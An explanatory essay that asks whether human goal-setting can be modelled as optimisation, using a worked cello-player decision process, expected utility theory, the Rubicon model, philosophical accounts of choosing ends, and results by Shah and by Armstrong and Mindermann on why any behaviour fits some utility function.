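# Can human goal-setting be modelled as optimisation, and what does choosing one's own objectives require?

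## Goals, rewards and what counts as optimisation

Goal-setting means coming to have a goal, as opposed to acting to reach it. Economists and AI researchers have mostly modelled the acting, and their standard tool is optimisation. They assign a fixed number to each outcome and treat the agent as picking whatever leads to the highest number. But people also seem to decide what their goals are, and some writers on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems act in line with human values) think the standard model therefore describes humans poorly. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "optimisation" means, and the word has several senses.

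A woman might leave a well-paid job to learn the cello. Perhaps she always wanted an absorbing life, expected the job to provide one, and has now found that the cello does so better. Or perhaps she used to want money and status, now wants to play the cello, and none of her earlier desires explains the new one. Her behaviour would look the same in either case.

### Final and instrumental goals

A person pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. David Hume gives a rough test for telling them apart in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, from his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He writes that willing a means is "only secondary", because it rests on the belief that the means will produce the desired effect and ends when that belief does. Suppose the cello player finds after a year that practice absorbs her no more than office work did.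 If she played as a means to an absorbing life, she should lose interest. If she carries on untroubled, playing has probably become a final goal.

A cello player who goes to a lesson every Tuesday may be pursuing a goal or following a habit, and the two would look similar. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, the computer scientist David Abel and the psychologist Mark Ho (2026) say that goals control behaviour rationally, whereas a desire may never affect behaviour and a habit may continue without serving any purpose. To test whether a rat has a goal, experimenters let it learn where the water is in a maze, then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they count that as evidence that it had a goal; if it keeps going there, habit is the likelier explanation. Goals also combine with new knowledge. A runner who wants to avoid injury, and learns that stretching helps,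 starts to stretch. The cello player shows the same flexibility if she drops a bad teacher and changes her bow hold on good advice, whereas someone acting from habit would keep going to the same lessons.

### A decision process with three states

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, usually models a task as a Markov decision process. In *Subjective functions* (2025), the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman describes this process as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state (in other versions, to each state and action). The agent has a policy, a rule for picking an action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

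Here is the cello player as a process with three states and invented numbers, one step to a year.

| State | Reward | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 5 | stay | Job |
| Job | 5 | leave | Lessons |
| Lessons | 1 | practise | Playing with probability 0.2, otherwise Lessons |
| Lessons | 1 | return | Job |
| Playing | 8 | carry on | Playing |

To compare policies we need one number for a whole future. The usual choice is the discounted return, which multiplies a reward *t* years away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a state under a policy π is the return the agent can expect from there:

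$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

It follows that a state's value equals its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state (the Bellman equation). If γ is 0.9, playing for ever is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. If *v* is the value of Lessons for someone who keeps practising, then *v* = 1 + 0.9(0.2 × 80 + 0.8*v*), so *v* = 55. Staying in the job for ever is worth 50, while leaving it is worth 5 + 0.9 × 55 = 54.5, so the best policy is to leave and practise.

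The model can represent both stories. In the first, the rewards never change, but she initially believes that each year of lessons gives her only a 0.05 chance of becoming a player. Leaving and persevering then scores about 34, well below the 50 for staying, so she stays. She resigns after a teacher hears her play and convinces her that the chance is more like 0.2. In the second, she knows the odds all along but initially gives Playing a reward of 2, so leaving scores about 20. She resigns when that reward rises to 8.

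Another possibility, which the stories left out, is that she became more patient. With γ at 0.8 and everything else as in the table, staying has a value of 25 and leaving about 21. It isn't obvious whether greater patience counts as wanting something new.

In this model, an agent can improve its beliefs about the odds with evidence while still maximising the same thing. But nothing in the process can produce the jump in reward from 2 to 8, because the reward function is part of the set-up and the agent's actions only move it between states. Gershman draws a similar line between choosing where to forage, which is an ordinary choice under one reward function, and having a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding.

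A utility function is broader than a reward function. It assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and an outcome can be an entire life history. Discounted return turns a reward function into a utility function over histories, though some preferences over histories, such as wanting to keep a promise, are hard to express as rewards for single states. The size of the numbers has no meaning in either case. As Abel and Ho explain, drawing on the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, a utility function is unique only up to an affine transformation, so multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding another constant leaves the preferences unchanged. If every reward in the table is doubled and increased by 3, leaving still scores higher than staying, by 139 to 130, so she still resigns.

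### Description, mechanism and norm

Someone who calls the cello player an optimiser might mean that her behaviour fits the pattern of maximising some function, whatever happens inside her. This is optimisation as description. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace it to rational choice theory, the economists' practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. Its mathematical support comes from representation theorems, of which von Neumann and Morgenstern's is the best known. Suppose an agent's preferences over uncertain prospects meet these conditions:

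- Completeness: the agent can rank any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: its preferences vary continuously with the probabilities.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others leaves their ranking alone.

Then there is a utility function whose expected value the agent acts as if it maximised. The theorem is silent about brains.

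Descriptions of this kind can allow for error. Machine-learning researchers often assume "Boltzmann rationality", in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If the cello player's expected utility is 54.5 for leaving and 50 for staying, she leaves with probability 0.5 when β is 0, 0.61 when it is 0.1, and 0.99 when it is 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are systematic, not random noise around the best choice. For example, people respond to how a question frames the options and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

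Optimisation as mechanism is the stronger claim that the agent represents an objective and searches for the option that scores highest on it, as the cello player would if she drew up the table and did the sums. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the same distinction between utility functions that generate preferences and those that merely represent them. They suspect that people often choose differently, by assessing the options under separate values, trying to bring those assessments onto a common scale, and then deciding. The second step can fail if, for example, the cello player rates the job highly for security and the cello highly for beauty but can't find a common scale for the two. She then neither prefers one option nor regards them as equal. A person can also take the first option that is good enough, which involves some search but no maximising.

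Defenders of the norm that a rational agent *ought* to maximise expected utility argue that anyone who violates the theorem's conditions is open to exploitation. Say the cello player can't rank the cello against the job, or against the same job with a smaller bonus, though she prefers the larger bonus to the smaller. She might swap the job for the cello, then the cello for the job with the smaller bonus, and end up worse off than she began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this unpersuasive, and cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that the cello player can avoid the trap by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the job with the larger bonus, she declines the one with the smaller. This looks like a good answer to the charge of exploitability, because the rule protects her from a sure loss without requiring a complete ranking.

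The cello player can satisfy one of these notions while failing another. If she resigned on the way home from a concert without comparing her options, her choice would still match the best policy in the table, so the description would hold even though no search took place. If she did the sums but swapped two digits, read the value of leaving as 45.5 and stayed, the mechanism would be at work, but her behaviour would fail to maximise the function she was using. She might also find no common scale for security and beauty, choose the cello anyway and stick to it. No single utility function would then capture her preferences, but if Thornley's reply succeeds, she would have done nothing irrational.

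Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. Framing experiments count against the descriptive claim but not the normative one, since people often fall short of norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that for a large class of utility functions, no tractable computation yields choices that obey the rationality conditions. This counts against the claim about mechanism, and also against the normative claim if nobody ought to do what they can't. All three claims can be true of someone whose objectives are appalling, because expected utility theory constrains how preferences fit together but offers almost no guidance on where the 8 in the table should come from.

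### Setting a goal and pursuing it

The psychologist Kurt Lewin separated the question of which goals a person will choose from the question of how she pursues a goal she already has. Jutta Heckhausen (2007), in *The Motivation-Volition Divide and Its Resolution in Action-Phase Models of Developmental Regulation*, distinguishes motivation (why people strive for certain goals) from volition (how they strive for the goals they have chosen). For a while some psychologists hoped that one theory would cover both. In expectancy-value theories, motivation depends on how much a person values an outcome and how likely she thinks it is, so what makes her choose a goal should also explain how hard she works for it.

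Expectancy-value theory is rather poor at explaining how hard people work towards a goal. On this theory, a setback should reduce effort by lowering the perceived chance of success, yet people often try harder when they meet an obstacle. In *Action Phases and Mind-Sets*, Gollwitzer (1990) treats this as a reason to restore Lewin's distinction between setting a goal and striving for it. The extra effort counts against a simple expectancy-value formula more than against optimisation in general, since an optimising planner might also work harder after a setback if more work would then make more difference.

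Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer placed goal-setting and goal pursuit in one sequence, which they called the Rubicon model of action phases. Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, describe four phases:

1. **Deliberation.** A person's motives produce more wishes than she can act on. She weighs them by desirability (how good the consequences would be) and feasibility (whether she can bring the outcome about, with the time and means she has), and she weighs each in the light of the others. The cello looks less attractive next to a wish to buy a house.
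2. **Planning.** She has committed herself and now works out when, where and how to act. Whether she acts at a given moment depends on the strength of her commitment and on how well the moment suits, compared with later opportunities and with her other goals.
3. **Action.** She carries out the plan, puts in more effort when it gets difficult, and resumes after interruptions.
4. **Evaluation.** She compares the result with what she expected. She may then drop the goal as achieved, lower her standard, or try again.

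The name refers to the step between deliberation and planning. Julius Caesar committed himself to civil war by crossing the river Rubicon with his army, and in the model a wish becomes a goal through a comparable commitment. A high score is not enough without that commitment, so the cello player may have rated the cello above her job for years, on both desirability and feasibility, and still have had only a wish.

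Some of the evidence comes from experiments comparing how people think before and after they settle on a goal. Gollwitzer and colleagues asked some participants to weigh a personal decision they had not yet made, and others to plan the steps towards a goal they had already chosen. Everyone then continued three unfinished fairy tales, supposedly as a test of creativity. The planners more often had their characters plan how to carry out a chosen goal. In a second study, participants saw slides of people with those people's thoughts, some about the pros and cons of a change and others about when, where and how to make it. Planners remembered the when, where and how better than the pros and cons, and those weighing a decision showed the reverse.

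The preparation may rehearse the same style of thinking that the test then measures. Rosa Puca and Heinz-Dieter Schmalt partly avoided this problem by letting some participants make a decision and interrupting others just before they made one. Achtziger and Gollwitzer count their work among the studies in which planners had more thoughts about execution. So there is decent support for the idea that people's thinking changes when they make a decision, but it is harder to judge how sharp that change is outside the laboratory.

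In the decision process, pursuing a goal means finding a good policy for a fixed reward function, and setting a goal means choosing that function. Gershman gives the agent a reward of 1 in a goal state *g* and 0 everywhere else, so choosing *g* is choosing what to maximise. This leaves open whether the choice is itself a kind of optimisation. In the Rubicon model it looks rather like one, because desirability and feasibility are similar to value and probability, and the motives that supply the wishes are already in place. But the search is limited. Deliberation ends once it reaches a preset level of clarity, which is higher for important decisions and lower when information is hard to obtain, and people rarely answer every question they might have asked.

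Hume and Kant disagree about whether reason can supply a person's goals. For Hume, reason is "the slave of the passions". It can direct an impulse by discovering causes and effects, but it can't produce one. He allows only two ways of calling a passion unreasonable: it rests on a false belief about what exists, or the person chooses means that won't achieve her end. Reasoning could therefore correct the cello player's estimate of the odds, but the move from 2 to 8 would have to come from her passions, either an older one or a new one that no argument produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason*, Kant's practical philosophy set out to answer Hume's low ranking of reason, among other views. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant defines an end as an object whose idea determines the will to act so as to produce it, and he argues that nobody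 can force an end on anyone else. An employer can keep the cello player at her desk but can't make the firm's profits her own end, since "I can have no end except of my own making". Kant also holds that reason can supply ends as well as means, among them one's own perfection, which might even cover learning an instrument. If Kant is right, she could have reasoned her way to a new final goal.

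## The argument that people choose what they optimise

Hume and Kant disagree about whether reason can produce a final goal, but both could accept that people think about their goals and sometimes live differently afterwards. The argument that people choose what they optimise starts from there:

1. People can represent many possible ends, including ends unconnected with what they need or perceive at the moment.
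2. They can ask which of these ends is worth pursuing.
3. Their answer can change what they do.
4. Therefore no fixed objective, and no feature of the present situation, settles what their goals are.

The three premises are easy to accept in the cello player's case. She can imagine life as a cellist, a nun or a property developer, ask which of those lives is worth having, and resign because of her answer. The conclusion is harder to accept because it makes two claims, and only the first follows from the premises. If she resigns today because of what she worked out last winter, today's circumstances alone didn't settle her goal, and a colleague in the same circumstances could stay. It doesn't follow that no fixed objective settles her goals, because she may have answered the question by a standard that never changes. In the story where she always wanted an absorbing life, all three premises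 are true and a fixed objective still settles her goals. To rule that out, the argument needs a further premise about the standard itself.

### Campolo's account of value in humans

In *Free agents*, Michele Campolo (2023) gives a version of the argument as part of a proposal for AI agents that reason about good and bad. It begins with what people can think about. Campolo thinks symbols, language and culture allow people to think in abstractions, while other animals' mental content stays closer to perception. Other animals can still think beyond the present, as scrub jays seem to do when they remember which food they hid, where and when.

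Some mental content also drives behaviour. Noticing that a road is closed changes how a person gets to the shops, while hunger changes what she sets out to do. On Campolo's account, evolution supplies the first drivers, which people experience as feeling good or bad. Hunger returns every day whatever a person concludes about it, but adults also act on what they judge valuable, and reasoning can change that judgement. Campolo's examples are a philosopher who revises her beliefs about value as she learns more ethics and acts on the new ones, and a former believer who no longer values religion or prayer.

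Campolo suggests that the question in premise 2 arises when people notice patterns in their own behaviour. They form beliefs like "I did this because of that" and realise that they could pursue other goals, including some that satisfy no evolutionary drive. It is then natural to ask whether any goal matters more than the others, or whether anything is worth doing at all.

The former believer is a weaker example than he seems. If he prayed to please God, then by Hume's test prayer was only a means, and he unsurprisingly stopped when he lost his faith. His final goal may have been to live rightly all along. The philosopher is a better example, because the belief she changed was about value. But she may always have wanted to do whatever is right and only learned from ethics what that is, in which case her final goal did not change.

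### Weak, moderate and strong readings

Whether these examples are good enough depends on what "people choose their goals" means.

| Reading | Claim | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Innate drives and the present situation don't dictate a person's goals | Premises 1 to 3, provided that the answer in premise 2 doesn't just report what serves an innate drive |
| Moderate | No criterion by which a person chooses goals stays fixed | Premises 1 to 3, plus the premise that she can question and replace any such criterion |
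| Strong | A person chooses some goals by no prior criterion at all | A choice that nothing she already cared about guided |

The weak reading allows drives and situations a great deal of influence on what people optimise, and claims only that reflection has some influence too. Campolo notes that people who ask what is worth doing often give similar answers, and attributes this partly to shared evolutionary biases such as empathy. Situations also matter, and only experiments can show how much.

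The moderate reading requires a case in which the criterion itself no longer applies. *Choosing Ends*, by the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008), gives one. Kate is a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which. She settles on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a "maieutic" end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends.

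Schmidtz argues that choosing surgery in order to have a career does not make surgery a means to having one, because the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. If Kate had become a surgeon purely for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to carry on. But once she has settled on a career, her wish to settle on one is satisfied, and her reasons for being a surgeon remain. She may still value having a career, as Schmidtz values having his car, but people don't need to pursue what they already have unless they are at risk of losing it. Schmidtz regards it as an empirical question whether people go on pursuing their ends for the reasons they first had. Someone who cultivated a love of writing to get a university job might well go on writing after retirement.

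Kate did need something to start from. Schmidtz quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who holds that people can't ask how to live unless they already care about some things. Schmidtz broadly agrees, but compares these starting points to launching pads, which do their job by being left behind. The disagreement with a defender of fixed objectives is partly a matter of logic. Let C(*c*, *t*) mean that *c* is a criterion by which Kate chooses goals at time *t*, where *t* ranges over the times when she chooses one:

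$$\text{Frankfurt's point: } \forall t\,\exists c\; C(c,t) \qquad\qquad \text{A fixed criterion: } \exists c\,\forall t\; C(c,t)$$

Frankfurt's point is that a person choosing what to optimise always has some criterion. It doesn't follow that she has a fixed criterion, meaning the same one every time, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother. The moderate reading denies that there is a fixed criterion, which is compatible with Frankfurt's point, but the strong reading contradicts his point.

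This shows that the moderate reading is coherent, but it is less clear, even on Schmidtz's own account, whether it is true of anyone. He treats the wish for a career as an instance of a more general end, finding things to live for. In the first of his three models, this end is simply given. In the second, a person has reason to pursue it because it helps her survive, and survival is given. In the third, survival also becomes a means to the ends she has acquired along the way, so the justifications form a circle and no end is left unjustified. But an end can acquire a justification and still have been present throughout. A defender of fixed objectives could say that Kate has been trying to find something to live for since she was a teenager, and still is. Schmidtz partly answers this by saying that people's will to survive varies in strength and that bare survival gives way to a commitment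 to surviving in a particular way. He also says that his models depict a possibility rather than an invariant feature of human nature.

Henry Richardson (1994) also argues that people can determine their ends rationally. His earlier *Rational Deliberation of Ends* explains how a person can spell out a vague guiding end in the way that best fits all her other ends, and extends the method to ultimate ends. If every end can change in light of the others, no particular goal has to stay. Strictly, fit itself is still a fixed criterion, but the ends that fit best would be different for a miser and a monk, so it is very unlike a reward function that assigns 8 to playing the cello.

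Another worry is that reflection may only work out what was already implicit in a person's starting point. A commenter on *Free agents* thought the post paid too little attention to the initial evaluation, and mentioned stories of sociopaths who learn what other people value and use this to manipulate them. The stories are anecdotal, but they illustrate how someone can understand a value without adopting it. Campolo replied that he expected some convergence between agents with different starting points but didn't know how much. If people's conclusions depend heavily on where they began, this is a bigger problem for the moderate reading than for the weak one, since the starting point might be acting as a hidden fixed criterion.

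These points do little to support the strong reading. Premise 2 even counts against it, because asking which end is worth pursuing means looking for something that would favour one over another. Not every criterion can rest on an earlier one, according to a regress argument, but an unchosen starting point would stop the regress as well as an unguided choice would. Campolo's example of a choice that a person's values leave open is whether to raise the left or the right arm when nothing depends on it. The strong reading fits that choice quite well but fits Kate's choice of surgery badly, since she already wanted a career and had views about what a good one would be.

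### The objection from hidden pleasure

Defenders of the weak reading often point to ascetics, converts and people who die for a cause. A sceptic can accept all three premises about these people and still reject the conclusion. Perhaps the monk considered other lives, asked which was best and acted on his answer, but judged by the pleasure or relief he expected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* calls this view psychological hedonism, a narrower form of the empirical claim that all motives are self-interested, which limits them to gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. If it is true, an innate drive sets everyone's final goal and reflection only finds ways to reach it.

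Some of the usual cases are poor evidence that people can choose an objective other than their own pleasure or relief. A monk who gives up food, sex and comfort to be free of craving is seeking something very like relief. A convert may be escaping the discomfort of beliefs that clash. Someone who dies for a cause can't enjoy the victory, but she may expect heaven, or dread a lifetime of guilt more than death.

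The hedonist also can't establish the case just by showing that pleasure was present. People are often pleased to achieve what they wanted, but, as Schmidtz points out, they would have nothing to be happy about if they hadn't cared about the achievement independently of the pleasure. Showing that pleasure helped produce the desire isn't enough either. Suppose a girl's parents praise her for sharing until she wants other children to be happy for its own sake. Her desire came from reward, but it is a desire for the other children's happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* covers an argument of this kind by Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz. They accept that learning by reward leaves a "taint" of egoism on such desires, but still count them as altruistic because of what the desires are for.

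So hedonism has to be a claim about final goals, which philosophers writing on altruism call "ultimate desires". It faces many apparent counterexamples. Bishop Joseph Butler observed in 1726 that revenge often involves a desire to see someone else harmed, a desire that is neither benevolent nor self-interested. People also seem to want to do their duty, to obey God, or to see great works of art preserved. A hedonist will say these desires are instrumental, and a list of examples can't settle whether they are.

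What could settle it is a situation in which people can get the feeling without achieving the goal. Social psychologists, among them C. Daniel Batson, have used this idea to study why people help. In In-Mind's *Altruism*, some of the researchers describe the design. They give participants an opportunity to help a person in need, having led some participants to feel strong empathic concern and others to feel little. They also vary whether helping is the most effective way to remove the other person's need or to reach an egoistic goal. The most popular egoistic explanation is that empathic concern is distressing and people help to get rid of the distress. One way to test it is to vary how easily participants can leave. For those who feel strong concern, the predictions are:

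| Ultimate goal | Leaving is hard | Leaving is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the other person's need | Help | Help |
| Relieve one's own distress | Help | Leave |

The predictions assume that leaving ends the distress and is easier than helping. Batson and Shaw (1991) reviewed the existing experiments in *Evidence for Altruism* and found "impressive support" for the hypothesis that empathic concern produces altruistic motivation. May (2011) notes in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* that this hypothesis entails that psychological egoism is false. Hedonism would then be false too. But a participant who stays when she could easily leave might be avoiding guilt or hoping for praise, so each egoistic explanation needs its own test. The experiments are also about helping a person in need, which is quite different from taking holy orders.

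We can imagine a similar test for someone ready to die for a cause, though it would be unethical to run. She is offered a drug that will convince her that the cause has won, with no guilt and no memory of taking it, while in fact the cause fails. If she only wants the feeling, she should take the drug, and if many apparent martyrs took it, their deaths would be much weaker evidence for the weak reading. If she refuses, the hedonist can say that she found the thought of taking it too painful. This claim is testable if we can measure the pain separately from her refusal. For instance, she could rate beforehand how she expects to feel immediately after accepting and immediately after refusing.

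If the hedonist treats a person's refusal as proof that she expected more pleasure from refusing, then "pleasure" means whatever a person pursues, and no behaviour could count against the theory. A defender of the weak reading can agree that people seek pleasure in this sense, because the word no longer refers to an innate drive.

Refuting hedonism would not establish the weak reading, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's point that natural selection might have given people ultimate desires for their children's welfare. A mother who dies for her child could therefore be acting on an innate drive unrelated to her own pleasure. Better evidence would come from a person who adopts a goal when an argument convinces her that it is worthwhile, keeps it when she moves to different surroundings, and gives it up if she finds a flaw in the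 argument. Campolo's philosopher might be like this, but she is an illustration, and someone would have to follow real philosophers over time to find out whether they are.

### Why determinism doesn't refute the argument

Premise 3 can be true even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do, which can seem to mean that nobody chooses a goal. The premise is that people's answers to the question of what is worth pursuing can cause them to act differently. If determinism is true, those answers have causes too, but they still affect what people do. If the philosopher had found the new ethical argument unconvincing, she would have gone on as before.

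If "the present situation" means the complete state of the world, including the philosopher's brain, a determinist will say that her situation determines her goals. On the weak reading, the phrase covers only her outward circumstances. Two people in the same outward circumstances can reach different goals because they reason differently, even if neither could have reached different ones.

Campolo illustrates the point with a robot. Its programmers give it rules for acting and rules for storing beliefs about value, such as a rule that after seeing yellow it should believe yellow is the most important colour. At first these beliefs have no effect. But the robot also has a mechanism that looks for conflicts between its actions and its beliefs about value. When the mechanism finds one, it saves an action that fits the beliefs better, makes the robot take that action the next time the situation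 arises, and overwrites the old rule. Eventually the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones. Every component is automatic, yet beliefs about value now guide what the robot does. The example therefore shows that acting on a belief about value requires no gap in the chain of causes. The robot hasn't reasoned about ends, however, because its belief about yellow is arbitrary and came from the programmers. Campolo's proposed agent would form such beliefs by reasoning it had learned, and the example doesn't show that anyone can build such an agent.

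People can still choose what they optimise when others can predict their choice. For example, most people would rather go for a walk than commit a murder. Their values make this choice predictable, and learning that someone had predicted it wouldn't change their minds.

The moderate reading is similarly compatible with determinism, because a deterministic process can replace each of a person's criteria in turn. The laws of nature stay the same throughout, but people don't consult them when deciding whether to become a surgeon, so they aren't a criterion in the relevant sense. Even the strong reading is strictly compatible with determinism, since a choice can have a cause without having a criterion. Determinism contradicts the strong reading only if that reading also includes the claim that nothing beforehand settled the choice.

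Some causes undermine the claim that a person chose. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* gives the example of a person who becomes uncontrollably angry after someone else injects him with a drug. His rage bypasses his judgement about what is worth doing. Campolo, drawing on the philosopher Alfred Mele, gives a more difficult example, in which a man grows up in a cult that censors every outside idea, shapes the way he reasons and convinces him that he is immune to fallacies. His goals come from his reasoning, and neither innate drives nor his present situation need dictate them. The weak reading could therefore be true of him, although few people would call his thinking free.

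## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising something

Defenders of fixed objectives can answer almost any example of a changed goal as they answered Kate's, by naming something broader that the person wanted all along. This is easy because it is mathematically true that any behaviour maximises some function. For the same reason, we learn almost nothing about people from the mere existence of such a function.

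### A utility function for anything

We can treat the cello player's whole life as one history, from school through the office to her resignation and the lessons. If we give that history a utility of 1 and every other possible history 0, she has maximised utility. If she had stayed at her desk or entered a convent, we would have given the 1 to that history instead, and she would still have maximised utility.

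This version only works once we know how her life turned out. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, describes one that covers an agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. For each history *h* so far and each possible next action *a*:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

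The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and would receive less under any other policy. The cello player's function assigns 1 to resigning after the concert, and also to giving up music after breaking her wrist, if that is what she would do. The function therefore already covers every change of mind she will have, or would have had in other circumstances.

Shah was answering an argument about advanced AI that starts from coherence arguments, like the one about swapping the job for the cello and back at a loss. These suggest that a very capable agent would look like a maximiser of expected utility, and many people think such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replies that any behaviour fits that description. A robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to each twitch. Nobody can exploit it, and it has no goal in the ordinary sense.

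Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still constrains behaviour, but how much it does so depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the cello player keeps paying a fee to go from her job to lessons and back. If outcomes are snapshots, she seems to have circular preferences, since she ends up where she started with less money. If outcomes are whole histories, she may simply like going round. Shah adds that most of the theorem's conditions concern gambles, so they don't apply in a world without chance. Someone who only sees an agent pick one history in such a world can satisfy the remaining condition, transitivity, by ranking that history first.

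### How to absorb a change of goal

Nobody would offer Shah's function as a theory of why people take up the cello. Economists have a more serious way of keeping the objective fixed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker propose to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Music is one of their examples. On their account a person doesn't value hours of music as such. She values music appreciation, which she produces from time and from a stock of personal capital, the skill and familiarity that earlier exposure has left her with:

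$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = f(t, S)$$

Here *M* is music appreciation, *Z* is everything else she values, *t* is time spent on music and *S* is her musical capital. The more capital she has, the more appreciation an hour produces, so she may spend more and more time on music even though *U*, which describes what she wants, never changes. The cello player's reward for playing would have risen from 2 to 8 because years of concerts had built up *S*.

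Whether this explains her resignation depends on how we find out what *S* is. If an economist infers her capital from her taking up the cello, the theory only restates what happened. If he measures it by hours of listening and years of lessons, and uses the same *U* for her colleagues, he can predict which of them will resign. The theory also implies that a young person has more reason to build up capital than someone near the end of her life. If an argument convinced her overnight that music was worth devoting a life to, the change would be hard to explain with this theory, because her listening history would be the same. The economist could count the argument as capital, but if anything that changes her behaviour counts as capital, the theory can fit any behaviour, as Shah's function can.

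Gershman describes a more general method. He remarks that anyone can rewrite a two-level model like his own, in which an agent chooses a goal and then pursues it, as a single "flat" decision process with a larger state. Modellers already do this with hunger. It seems to belong to the agent, but they can redraw the boundary and list it among the facts about the environment. They can do the same with a person's tastes, which turns the cello player's three states into six with one reward function for all of them:

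| | Old tastes | New tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 5 | 5 |
| Lessons | 1 | 1 |
| Playing | 2 | 8 |

Suppose her tastes have a 0.1 chance of shifting each year, whatever she does, and never shift back. With γ at 0.9 and the same odds of becoming a player as before, staying is worth about 52 while she has her old tastes, and leaving is worth at most about 49. Once her tastes shift, leaving is worth 54.5, which is more than staying. So she resigns when her tastes change, as she did in the story where she came to want something new, but here the reward function never changes.

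A maximiser of the flat version's rewards, though, counts what she will enjoy later at its later value. If her tastes changed only when she became a player, and she knew this, she would resign at once, because the reward for playing would then be 8. A woman who judged the future by what she values now would put that reward at 2 and stay. Some flat reward function fits her as well, but it isn't the one in the table. Asking people to choose between futures that would change their tastes could therefore show which of these two functions fits them better.

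Gershman keeps two levels, even though one would do, for two reasons. Once the agent has settled on a goal, it can look for a good policy among three states instead of six, and the saving is much larger with a thousand possible goals. The agent may also stick with a poor goal for too long, as people do. These are claims about mechanism, and the mathematical equivalence of the two models doesn't count against them.

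### One policy, many objectives

Perhaps we could recover the cello player's real objective by watching her closely enough. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a reward function from behaviour in this way. They usually assume that people choose the best action, or choose it with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption.

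A person can be modelled as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits her observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer is assumed to know π perfectly, so watching her further could not help.

At least three pairs fit the cello player's policy of leaving, practising and carrying on:

| Planner | Reward function |
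|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for leaving, practising and carrying on, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for leaving, practising and carrying on, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |

Under the first pair, she loves everything she does. Under the second, she hates everything she does and always acts against her own preferences. Under the third, she wants nothing. The first pair is close to Shah's construction, but uses states where Shah uses histories.

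The same trick works on sensible descriptions. For any planner *p*, define its negative by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A far-sighted planner with rewards of 5, 1 and 8 for the job, lessons and playing behaves exactly like a far-sighted planner who tries to do as badly as possible with rewards of −5, −1 and −8. Any reward function fits her policy, because it can be paired with the indifferent planner. If her rewards could be anything, then whatever someone does to help her, they would fall short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function she might have.

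We can't tell whether she loves music or hates it by choosing the simplest explanation, even though hatred combined with perfect perversity sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Running any fitting planner on its reward function produces π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. A programmer who has π can construct each pair in the table with a few more lines, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Negating a sensible pair also takes only a few more lines, so the explanations based on love and hatred are nearly equally simple.

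They also argue that the sensible pair is more complicated than the pairs in the table because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description of a shopper has to separate this effect from what she wants and get its size right. People also disagree about which choices are rational and change their minds when someone argues with them, so much of the information in a sensible description comes from the person giving it.

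This last part is stated as a conjecture. The other results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. But the result about negated pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it already undermines the hope that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would reveal what they want.

People do infer each other's desires, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Most of us would assume that a woman who practises the cello for four hours a day and hums on the way home likes music. We would surely be right, but her behaviour alone doesn't establish that, nor could it settle whether she always wanted an absorbing life or came to want something new. Evidence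 about what goes on inside her might help, since a planner in this sense is only a mapping from rewards to behaviour, and many different processes could carry it out. We would still need to assume something about which of those processes counts as wanting.

### What a reward function can't express

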